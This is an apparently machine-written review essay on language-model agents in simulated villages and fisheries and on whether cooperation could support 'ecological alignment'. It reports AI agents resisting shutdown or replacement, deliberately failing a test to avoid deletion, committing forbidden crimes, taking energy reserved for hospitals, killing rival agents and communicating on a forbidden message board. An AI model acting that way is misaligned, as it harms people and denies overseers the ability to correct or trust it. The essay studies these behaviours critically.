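# Self-organising cooperation among language-model agents, and whether it can support ecological approaches to alignment

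## Cooperation among agents, and the claim that it could align them

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text from very large amounts of it. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, where it reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, receives the result and starts again. Researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated villages, markets and fisheries to see how they treat one another. Sometimes the agents share resources, divide up work and settle on rules without being told to.

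Some researchers conclude from this that cooperation could align agents, meaning that the agents would act as the people responsible for them, and those they affect, would want. Developers mostly pursue alignment by training a model on people's judgements of its answers and by giving it written rules. Under the proposal called ecological alignment, they would instead build an environment in which cooperating agents gain resources and last longer, and let good conduct develop there. Whether the experiments support this proposal depends on how spontaneous the cooperation was, how well it held up when resources ran short, and whether anyone outside the group gained from it.

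### What happens in one round

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. The language model is one part of the agent, alongside other parts for memory, planning, using tools and acting.

In a typical multi-agent simulation, a conventional program keeps track of the world, including each agent's position and energy and the location of food. Each round, the program sends the language model a prompt for each agent, containing the fixed rules and the part of the world that agent can see. The model replies with text, from which the program extracts an action. The program then applies the action, works out the consequences (energy spent, food eaten, agents dead) and begins the next round. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is usually a note that the model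 wrote earlier and the program pastes back into the prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) print one such turn in full in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* The agent has 343 units of energy. It can see ten energy sources and four other agents, one of them its own offspring, and it has its notes from the last three rounds. It then fills in a form with its next move, any energy it wants to give away, any agent it wants to attack, a message and a new note. This agent stays where it is, gives nothing, attacks nobody, and tells its neighbours that it will coordinate resource collection for the good of the "colony". Agents can talk about cooperating for only one unit of energy per message, so a measure of cooperation has to count what they do.

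### Cooperation, dilemmas and selection

Biologists define cooperation narrowly. In *How Populations Cohere*, Nowak and Sigmund (2007) describe it as one individual bearing a cost, c, so that another gets a benefit, b. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a wider definition, in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes help that has no cost to the helper, such as forwarding a document to a colleague.

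Cooperation is hard because the helper has to give something up. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. If both agents help, each gets 2. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. An agent is always better off by 1 if it doesn't help, whatever the other does, but two agents who both reason this way get 0 instead of 2. A situation in which each agent gains by taking more or giving less, but all lose if everyone does so, is called a social dilemma.

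Larger groups often face the same trap when they share a common-pool resource, a limited stock that many can draw on and where what one takes is lost to the others. In a fishery, for example, each boat keeps its whole catch, while the entire fleet is left with fewer fish. Groups of people often escape the trap through norms, which are shared rules of conduct that members follow and expect others to follow, such as a limit on catches. Members may punish those who break these rules.

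*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that most common-pool experiments with language models give the agents an explicit reward function tied to their actions, whereas people often cooperate without knowing the payoffs. An agent given the payoffs may simply be calculating which action maximises its reward.

Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among a group's members rather than from a central plan. This order may not be cooperative. Zhang and colleagues review one simulation in which a town's residents fell into roles and daily routines, and another in which minor chance events could set off an escalation towards war between nations.

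Selection is the process by which agents or strategies that do well persist and multiply while others disappear. The copying can be genetic or cultural, as when agents imitate a successful neighbour. Survival pressure is a rule that stops an agent from running when it has used up its energy or its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write). This removes agents but doesn't copy the successful ones. In self-play, where every agent runs on the same model, a death removes one copy without changing the model, and the survivors may differ from the dead in little more than their position and their notes. Selection can change what the agents are like only if they differ in character and something copies the successful ones.

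### Four steps of spontaneity

Spontaneous cooperation is help that agents give other agents when neither the instructions nor the stated goal includes helping them. Experiments that fit this definition differ widely, so it helps to grade them by what the agents' instructions contain.

1. Cooperation is the stated goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents work on tasks that require pieces of information held by others. Each round they can request what they need and answer other agents' requests, at no cost to themselves, in the service of the group's performance. Help at this step is compliance, though not every model complies.
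2. Cooperation is among the permitted actions. Masumori and Ikegami set their agents no goal in the basic version of their simulation, but the rules state that an agent can share energy, and the form has a line for it. The same is true of attacking.
3. Cooperation is possible but unmentioned. The agents have only neutral moves, and cooperating means making those moves with restraint. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a Cournot game, an economist's model of a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own move alone.
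4. Cooperation is forbidden. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents whose operators meant them to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board.

Most of the arguments about spontaneity concern the second and third steps. Masumori and Ikegami call their agents' sharing spontaneous, and it was, in the sense that nobody requested it. But a line marked "Share" appeared every round, which suggested the option to the agents. Choosing an option that was offered is weaker evidence of spontaneity than coming up with sharing unprompted.

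The two steps are also not sharply distinct. The agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tended to cooperate when the prompts covered several rounds and gave a non-zero-sum context, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Such prompts come close to hinting that the agents should cooperate.

The scale is based only on what the experimenters wrote. The models had already learned from human writing, which is full of people sharing, bargaining and keeping promises, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may absorb social rules of thumb from it. "Nobody told them to" can therefore only mean that nobody in the experiment did. A higher step also does not mean better cooperation, since cooperation at step 4 is the most spontaneous but is the kind that the people in charge had tried to rule out.

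### When helping pays

An agent may share once for any number of reasons, but whether sharing can last when each act leaves the sharer worse off is a separate question. Evolutionary theory has a simple answer for one important case, direct reciprocity, in which the same two individuals meet repeatedly.

Suppose that after each meeting the pair meets again with probability w. The average number of meetings is then 1/(1 − w). Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, compare two strategies. A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and goes on helping as long as the other does. A defector never helps. Two reciprocators each gain b − c at every meeting, while a defector who meets a reciprocator gets b once and nothing afterwards. Among reciprocators, then, defecting brings no advantage if

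(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, and therefore

w ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is 1/3. If w is 1/2, the pair meets twice on average, so a reciprocator earns 4 and a defector earns 3. If w is 1/5, the pair meets 1.25 times on average, and a reciprocator earns 2.5, less than the defector's 3. If w is exactly 1/3, both earn 3, which is why the published versions of the condition require w to be strictly greater than c/b.

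The condition covers whether cooperation survives once it is common, but not how it starts. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 at each first meeting and never gets anything back. With the same payoffs and w at 1/2, reciprocators score higher than defectors only when they make up more than half of the population. With w at 0.9, any share above one in eighteen is enough.

Uncertainty about which round will be the last also helps sustain cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund explain that players who know the number of rounds do best to defect in the last one. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they do best to defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Mistakes make cooperation less stable. In evolutionary tournaments that Nowak and Sigmund ran with occasional errors, strict reciprocators displaced defectors and then gave way to more forgiving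 ones. The forgiving ones drifted into helping unconditionally, which let defectors take over again. Later simulations found a strategy that lasted much longer, but in most such models cooperation comes and goes.

Scarcity changes all three quantities. A unit of energy is worth more to a giver who is close to starving, so c rises. Either agent is more likely to die before the next meeting, so w falls. But b also rises, because the same unit may save the recipient's life. The formula alone does not determine whether the net effect favours cooperation, but it does give a reason to distrust predictions about how agents will behave under scarcity that are based on how they behave when energy is plentiful.

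In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which language-model agents gather food and leave artifacts for others to find, agents shared energy under every condition but were most aggressive where food was abundant.

For language-model agents, the condition w ≥ c/b is more useful as a benchmark than as a prediction. It identifies the behaviour that an environment would sustain if success determined which agents or strategies continued. A model need not act according to its payoffs. It may give at a loss because the text it learned from commends generosity, or withhold help that it could have given at no loss.

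### From cooperating agents to aligned ones

The ecological claim is that agents share without being told to, that survival pressure makes sharing advantageous, and that the cooperation then extends to people and their values. Masumori and Ikegami, who propose ecological alignment on the basis of their simulation, describe a form of alignment in which "survival pressures render cooperation and value alignment advantageous". The claim depends heavily on whom the agents cooperate with and whose values they align with, which this phrase does not specify.

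Even if the first two links always hold, the third does not follow, because the reciprocity condition contains only c, b and w, with no term for anyone outside the pair. If, with the earlier numbers, an outsider loses 5 every time one agent helps the other, each act of help leaves the three parties worse off by 3 in total. The threshold for the pair is still one third, so their cooperation is exactly as stable as before.

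Cooperation among some agents often harms others. In the Cournot game, firms that cooperate restrict output, so their customers pay higher prices. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, class this as collusion, a failure in which agents cooperate in competitive settings where people do not want them to. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies the standard mechanisms of cooperation, including reciprocity, to tumours, where cells help one another without benefiting the body. Dafoe and colleagues, who want AI systems to become better at cooperating, warn that this ability can be used to exclude others, and they ask researchers not to conflate "cooperative AI" with "aligned AI".

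A group of agents can cooperate without being aligned with people, and the reverse is also possible. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents faithfully serving their own users can still end up in conflict if those users' interests diverge.

The third link could still be true, but it requires a separate premise that people are among the partners the agents depend on. Masumori and Ikegami assume something like this when they write that agents which align with societal values gain resources and support. Their simulation could not test this assumption about who would control the resources, because its world contained only agents.

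Even when an agent's partners are people, reciprocity achieves less than alignment requires. It gives the agent reason to treat people well only while it expects to need them again, and that reason disappears once w falls below c/b. It rewards the conduct that people can observe, which may differ from the conduct they would want. It also favours people who have something to give or withhold, while alignment also concerns those the system affects who have nothing to trade.

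## The Sugarscape experiment: sharing in plenty, attacks in scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami drew their proposal for ecological alignment from a simulation they published in August 2025. Its agents shared energy when food was plentiful, and some killed each other for energy when there was no food.

The design is based on Sugarscape, a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in 1996. Its agents live on a grid of cells that hold sugar, and each agent walks to the richest cell it can see, choosing the nearest if several are tied (*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, 2025). *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reports that, with a few added abilities, these agents formed ethnic groups, drew borders and traded across them. Masumori and Ikegami's version replaces the fixed rule with a language model.

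### The rules of the world

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one cell, 1 to stay put, and 1 to send a message. An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 units, enough for 25 moves, and uses the source up. Reproducing takes 150 units and is possible only while fewer than 60 agents are alive. An agent dies when its energy runs out. Agents can share energy or attack in addition to their move, and the prompt lists no energy use for either action.

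Each turn, the model receives the agent's energy, age, parent and descendants, along with its surroundings, messages and notes from the last three steps. The basic prompt sets no goal but lists sharing as an option, and the next line adds that agents can "attack and kill" others to get their energy.

Masumori and Ikegami tested whether the word "kill" caused the violence. In preliminary runs, they replaced the phrase containing it with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved much as before. This rules out that one word as the cause, but every version still offered attacking as an option.

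Other parts of the prompt probably matter too. It mentions dying, a parent and descendants, and it requires the model to describe its "thoughts and feelings" before choosing a move. This has the model play a creature that can die, though the prompt gives that creature no goal.

The study tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model's output was partly random, so the same situation could turn out differently from one trial to the next.

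### Sharing when food is plentiful

The long runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, with the population capped at 60. When energy was abundant, agents reproduced and shared without being asked. They rarely did anything senseless, such as ignoring food. Their priorities seemed to differ depending on the model. Some looked after themselves, some put energy into offspring, and some gave up energy for the group.

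Agents gave up little by sharing in these conditions. In the turn described in the previous section, the agent had 343 units, enough to stand still for 343 steps, and could see ten sources worth another 500. Giving 10 units to a neighbour with 5 left would have used about 3% of its reserve and tripled the neighbour's remaining time. When a gift takes so little from the giver and helps the recipient so much, even a small chance of meeting again makes it worthwhile. A calculating agent would share here, and so would a generous one or one imitating generous people in its training text. The agents did share, but we can infer little from this about why.

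The population cap also helped to keep conditions easy. Births stopped when the population reached 60, even if the food could have supported more. Without the cap, abundant food would have let the population grow until agents eventually competed for it.

### Two agents and no food

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents in a world with no food and gave each 20 units of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3%. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. One agent that was low on energy and had already been attacked wrote: "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings."

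The table shows what each of these choices could achieve, assuming that the agents act at once and that a killer takes all of its victim's energy. An agent that stays put uses 1 unit per step, so the pair begins with enough energy for 40 steps between them.

| What the agents do | Steps left for A | Steps left for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay put | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A gives B 10 units, then both stay put | 10 | 30 | 40 |
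| A gives B everything | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A kills B, then stays put | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Both walk in search of food | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Without food, sharing only moves remaining time from one agent to the other. Because the agents start with equal amounts, a gift also shortens the time both are alive. A complete gift and a killing leave the world in the same state, with one survivor holding 40 units, but the agent that dies chooses this outcome only when it makes the gift.

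The reciprocity condition from the previous section also shows that reciprocity cannot sustain sharing in this world. For each shared unit, the giver loses one step and the recipient gains one, so c equals b and the condition w ≥ c/b becomes w ≥ 1. The pair would have to be certain of meeting again after every meeting, which is impossible because both are certain to die.

The agents, however, could see only the cells around them and did not know that there was no food further away. Sharing makes more sense if there might be some. Suppose one agent has made eight moves and has 4 units left, while the other has waited for eight steps and has 12. A gift of 4 leaves each with 8, and both may then live long enough to find food. Sharing doesn't allow any extra searching, though, because 40 units are enough for 20 moves, whichever agent makes them.

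So Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts were not much of a survival strategy, since they shortened the giver's survival time without increasing the pair's total. They are better evidence of spontaneous cooperation than the sharing in the long runs, because the agent gave something up with little prospect of a return. They also pose a problem for the idea of a survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami count protecting oneself, producing offspring and sacrificing resources for the group all as survival-oriented behaviour. If killing a neighbour and giving it one's last energy both qualify, it is hard to see what two starving agents could do, short of acting at random, that would count against the theory.

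### What six trials can show

The percentages in the two-agent test (83.3%, 50% and 16.7%) are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials per condition, or possibly some multiple of six.

If there were only six trials, the figures are very imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval for five attacks in six trials runs from 36% to almost 100%. The same goes for Claude 3.5 Haiku's sharing. Even a model that never attacked in six trials might still attack up to 46% of the time.

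The evidence for a framing effect also comes from a small sample. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, or from five attacks in six trials to one in six. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the sentence made no difference. Six attacks can be distributed over twelve trials in 924 ways, of which 36 put exactly five attacks in the default condition and 1 puts all six there. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 74 out of 924, or p ≈ 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

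With twelve trials per condition, the same percentages would give p ≈ 0.003, so whether the result is firm evidence or only suggestive depends on the number of trials. GPT-4o was also one of several models tested with the extra sentence, and comparing more models makes it more likely that one will show a large change by chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in 50% of trials with or without the sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text is inconsistent with its table of results. According to the text, Flash refrained from attacking only under the default prompt, which would mean that calling the situation a game made it more violent. Until this inconsistency is resolved, Flash's result can't support either side.

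The results don't support the conclusion's further claim that larger models behaved more aggressively. Several of the larger models never attacked, and neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 appears in the abstract's list of models that did.

### Treasure behind poison

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told a single agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, nearly every model did so in all trials. In the other version, a zone of poison lay in the way, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the treasure in 33.3% of these trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini models still reached it every time.

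For one model, a fall from six successes in six to two in six gives p ≈ 0.06, which again misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But four models showed the same fall, which is much harder to attribute to chance, so the poison warning almost certainly changed what these agents did.

The reason for the change is less clear, because the prompt didn't say whether agents should risk death to get the treasure. An agent might turn back because it is disposed to stay alive. It might also take the warning as part of the instructions, since people who mention a deadly hazard usually want it avoided. Or it might infer that a dead agent can't collect anything, and turn back to do the task properly.

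Hesitation could also explain some of the failures. Masumori and Ikegami counted sideways steps and other delays near the edge of the poison. GPT-4o averaged 11.0 of these, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1. An agent that spends 11 of its 20 steps hesitating may run out of time even if it never refused to cross.

A single drive to survive also doesn't explain the two experiments well, because how strongly a model seemed to value its survival in one did not reliably predict its behaviour in the other. GPT-4o was consistent, since it attacked when starving and mostly stayed out of the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away in the two-agent test, yet mostly failed to cross the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time.

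### Whether scarcity brings attacks in other worlds

Masumori and Ikegami appear not to have revised the paper, and no one appears to have replicated it exactly. *You Only Align Once* (2026) also puts 100 language-model agents into a Sugarscape, where they trade sugar and spice, but it examines how cooperation spreads from a few "seed" agents. The closest comparisons come from simulated worlds with different rules, and their results differ on whether attacks rise as food runs short.

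Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid and varied how much food each one used per turn. Two runs at the lowest consumption rate produced 76 and 85 attacks. The highest rate produced 19, mostly because the agents died so quickly. Attacks fell from roughly one in eight actions at the lowest rate to one in eleven at the highest, so scarcity didn't make the average agent more violent. Trade peaked at an intermediate rate, with 29 exchanges, compared with 11 and 12 at the lowest rate and 8 at the highest. Every rate except the lowest was run only once, so the peak could be due to chance.

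In another run from the same study, Pasichnyk kept food costs at the lowest level but used a slightly smaller grid and let agents reproduce with partners and send messages. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns. One run proves little, but the contrast with 76 and 85 attacks in other runs suggests that the actions available to agents can matter more than the amount of food.

In *TerraLingua*, the simulated world from the previous section where agents leave artifacts for others, agents can also give energy to one another or take it. Another language model labelled instances of aggression, which were rare in every condition. They were more common with abundant food (0.093 per agent) than in most of the scarce conditions, but the highest rate, 0.12, came in a scarce world where agents could not read one another's artifacts. The comparison is complicated because agents in the abundant world also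 had a much longer memory, and because the researchers gave most agents personality traits, such as dominance, partly to offset the models' cooperative habits.

Sharing is just as sensitive to the set-up. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) told groups of four identical agents to survive for 13 turns. They tested 11 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average number of energy transfers was effectively zero. Haiku almost never shared in this world, though it shared in five of six trials in the other. But this world gave its agents an explicit survival goal, and an agent could transfer energy only after walking to a particular table where the recipient was also present. The agents could also draw on a shared battery, so they had less need for gifts.

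Unlike Sugarscape, this experiment included people outside the group of agents. Agents could take energy from a forbidden supply that powered hospitals and homes, which the prompt described as a major ethical violation. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever took energy that people relied on, but in the same runs it failed to share with other agents. Some other models took the forbidden energy often, up to 36 times in one simulation, and nearly half of the models did so more often when resources were short.

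The nearest test on more recent models is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days. Each version had ten agents, who had to act to earn energy and could die without it. They had tools for punching, stealing and arson, but explicit rules forbade using them. In four versions, all the agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each version. The fifth used a mixture of the four models. Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, published counts of the crimes.

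| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

These figures come from one representative run per town, although Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcome. The towns had identical starting conditions and rules, so the differences between the single-model towns came from the models and the events their agents set off. A town's level of violence was a poor guide to whether its residents survived. The most violent town kept all its residents, while the second most peaceful lost all of them.

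The behaviour of the GPT-5-mini agents is the hardest to reconcile with a general survival instinct. They rarely harmed each other, but they failed to do what was needed to get energy, and all died within seven days.

Agents running on Claude committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but in the mixed town, alongside agents running on other models, some of them turned to intimidation and theft. This complicates any ranking of models. An experiment with two copies of one model, like the two-agent Sugarscape test, can't show how other models influence an agent's behaviour.

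### An instinct or an effect of the prompt

Masumori and Ikegami trace their agents' behaviour to human writing about staying alive, getting resources and dealing with rivals, from which a model may learn that kind of reasoning. In places they call the result a "genuine" survival instinct, but elsewhere they leave open whether the agents have formed real goals or are matching patterns.

The main rival explanation also traces the behaviour to human writing. In this account, the model recognises a story about starving creatures and continues it the way such stories usually go. If the agent is playing a role in this way, its behaviour should change when the scenario is described differently, whereas an agent with a survival instinct should still favour its own survival.

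The effect of the game sentence fits both a real instinct and role-play. Masumori and Ikegami argue that if GPT-4o had only been playing strategically, calling the situation a game should not have made it less aggressive, so its earlier attacks may have reflected a real instinct. But the sentence stopped most of the killing without changing the agent's energy or the absence of food. We would also expect this from a model that had been playing a desperate character and was then given a different part. For this reason, and because there were few trials, the game result is only weak support for an instinct.

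Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested how a single added sentence affects newer models, using much more data. Agents in a group that could not feed all its members voted on a rule that would permanently remove one of them. They accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no added sentence, 91% after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after one about self-interest. Each figure pools 80 votes across eight models, so chance can't explain the gap. Rehm concludes that there is "almost no stable disposition to discover".

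A third explanation is that an agent with a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't finish the task afterwards. This requires neither an instinct nor a role. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take this view in *SurvAIval*, writing that the incentive comes from the objective, "not from a survival instinct". The explanation doesn't apply easily to the basic Sugarscape runs, where the agents had no objective, unless the models inferred one from the prompt. It does apply to the treasure task, where it predicts that an agent will turn back if it expects to die before reaching the treasure and otherwise go ahead.

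In their own experiment, they ran 15 models, many of them from 2026, through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person lets the agent make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept being shut down or replaced. The agents acted to prevent or delay the outcome in 26.4% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models come from the same developer, so if pre-training on human text gives every model a survival drive, something later in training must be able to suppress most of it.

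Zhang, Li and colleagues also compared pairs of situations that differed in who or what stood to lose. This separates the explanations better than changing the story does. Some results suggest self-protection. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. Other results count against that explanation. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove them, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. An agent asked to uninstall itself resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

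The role-play explanation doesn't account for everything either. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%, a much smaller effect than the game sentence seemed to have on GPT-4o. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation characteristic inside the model. It suggests that developers could detect and reduce the behaviour through a "persona vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Such a pattern would show that the behaviour has an identifiable basis in the model, but it would not by itself show whether the behaviour is an instinct or a well-learned role, because playing a role also requires internal machinery.

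On balance, the Sugarscape results are too weak to justify the word "instinct". Models responded differently to the same starvation, with one killing other agents while another gave to them. The apparent drive also did not carry over from one test to the next, and the evidence on framing is limited. Some newer models do protect themselves even when the wording changes, but how often varies enormously, and they sometimes protect a tool or a clinic's records just as readily. *The Energy Society* (2026), a later simulation in which agents stop running when they have spent their budget, uses "survival" only as an analogy and does not claim that the agents are living organisms.

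Whichever explanation is right, an agent playing a character with a survival instinct can do real damage once it has tools, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out. But the difference matters for ecological alignment, which relies on survival pressure to make agents cooperate. Changing the environment should change agents' conduct if they respond mainly to what actually happens to them. But if they respond mainly to how their situation is described, a sentence in the prompt could determine whether they share or kill in the same environment.

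## Managing a shared resource: the fishery and energy-reserve experiments

In the Sugarscape tests, the experimenters decided how much food there was. A group that lives off a common-pool resource partly controls its own supply, because what it leaves today determines how much there will be tomorrow. Agents can therefore cooperate by taking less, without giving each other anything, and can ruin themselves by taking too much, even if they never attack each other.

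### The fishery in GovSim

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. A "mayor" then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. The remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. A group survives if its stock lasts 12 months.

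Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a pasture with 100 hectares of grass. In the other, factory owners make widgets beside a river, and each pallet of widgets pollutes 1% of the water.

Because the stock doubles, the group can safely take half of it. If the lake holds h tons and the group takes x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), which is at least h as long as x is no more than h/2. From a full lake, that allows 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. To fill the lake again, the group has to limit its next catch to 30 tons instead of 50, so each agent gives up 4 tons if they share the cut equally. The overfisher ends up 6 tons ahead and the others 4 tons behind, which makes this a social dilemma.

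The prompt told each agent to optimise its income over many months, and Piatti and colleagues worded it to avoid nudging the agents towards restraint or greed. That puts GovSim at the third step of the spontaneity scale. Even a selfish agent that plans ahead would want to preserve the stock, because catching 10 tons a month for a year yields 120 tons, while five agents that empty the lake immediately get 20 tons each. The stock's survival therefore mainly shows that agents can plan and coordinate.

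Most of the models failed to sustain the shared resource. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% (8 of its 15 runs across the three scenarios), compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo. Many of the others used up the entire stock in the first month.

Even successful groups were easily disrupted. Piatti and colleagues ran four GPT-4o agents together for three months, then added a fifth that cared only about its own profit. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the average income per agent dropped by almost half. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

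Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of communication by removing the discussion phase for the four models that survived more than 10% of the time. Communication reduced overuse by 21% (the paper's results section gives 22%). In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. When the models answered test questions about what they would harvest on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

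Piatti and colleagues suspected that most models failed because they couldn't foresee how everyone's catches together would affect the stock, so they tried universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everyone did this?" Groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent earned 29 more units. However, the sentence they added to the agents' memory included the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock if everyone did the same. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether agents reasoned about fairness or simply used that number.

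### Other wordings and newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and extended it to more models. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, with each agent taking 20 tons, exactly a fifth of the fish. The agents divided the stock evenly but did not account for the fish needing to breed, so it is hard to call this greed. With the universalization sentence in its prompt, the same model survived and caught the maximum of 120 tons per agent.

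Another experiment mixed models within a group. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then cut back when the others objected, and the group survived every time. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents survived one run in three, and groups with three collapsed in the first month. Agents make their first catch before their first conversation, so a group can collapse before its members have a chance to persuade each other.

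Changing the story had a larger effect than most changes of model. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but changed the setting to a shared house where residents have to clear the rubbish that piles up. Eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing.

Instructions about strategy can also change the outcome. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini agents build up industry and armies at the expense of a shared biosphere. Agents without an assigned strategy were more likely to sustain the biosphere. Some assigned strategies led to ecological collapse or to wars that left one survivor. People had written the aggression into the prompt in that game, whereas the GPT-4o-mini agents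 that emptied the lake had no such instruction.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Rehm, whose experiment with voting to remove a group member used a version of the GovSim fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons per round and drops out if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm first tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, letting agents talk but not make laws. When the lake's capacity stayed at 100 tons, all five agents lasted 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs. This looks similar to GPT-4o's result from 2024, but Rehm's test is harder because agents can fail by catching too little as well as too much.

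Groups running on Mistral Large 3 never overfished the full-sized lake, yet on average fewer than two of the five agents were left at the end. Groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted less than three rounds. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a failure that, like that of the Mistral groups, involves too much caution. Its agents don't use new capacity even when they share evidence of it.

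All five GPT-5.4 Mini agents survived every run on the full-sized lake. They caught 70% of the lake's sustainable yield in equal shares, which gave each agent exactly the 7 tons it needed. Rehm then reduced the lake's capacity to 65 tons over the first few rounds. There was still just enough fish for everyone over the whole game, provided the agents saved some of the early surplus. Instead, they kept catching about 35 tons a round in total, and the fish stock collapsed in the eighth round of every run.

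Taking 35 tons a round had worked while fish were plentiful, but a lake of 65 tons can replace only 32.5 tons a round, 2.5 less than the group needs. The first catch of 35 leaves 30 tons, which double to 60. The second leaves 25, which double to 50, and the third leaves 15, which double to 30. That is too little to feed the group in the fourth round.

Across all eight models, the proportion of runs in which all five agents survived fell from 52.5% to 5% in the shrinking lake. In every condition, a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable share in at most 1.08% of catches. An agent could take several times its own share without exceeding that threshold, but the low rate rules out extreme overfishing by one agent as the usual cause of collapse.

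### How a reserve regrows

GovSim's fish double however few are left, provided that the stock stays above the point of collapse. Most living stocks behave differently. A nearly empty lake has few fish to breed, and a nearly full one has little spare food. Ecologists often describe this with logistic growth. If S is the current stock, K the most that the environment can hold and r the growth rate, the stock gains

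rS(1 − S/K)

in each round. The factor S makes growth small when the stock is small, and the factor (1 − S/K) makes it small when the stock is close to its limit. The maximum lies halfway. Growth changes with S at the rate r(1 − 2S/K), which is zero when S = K/2, and putting K/2 into the formula gives a maximum of rK/4.

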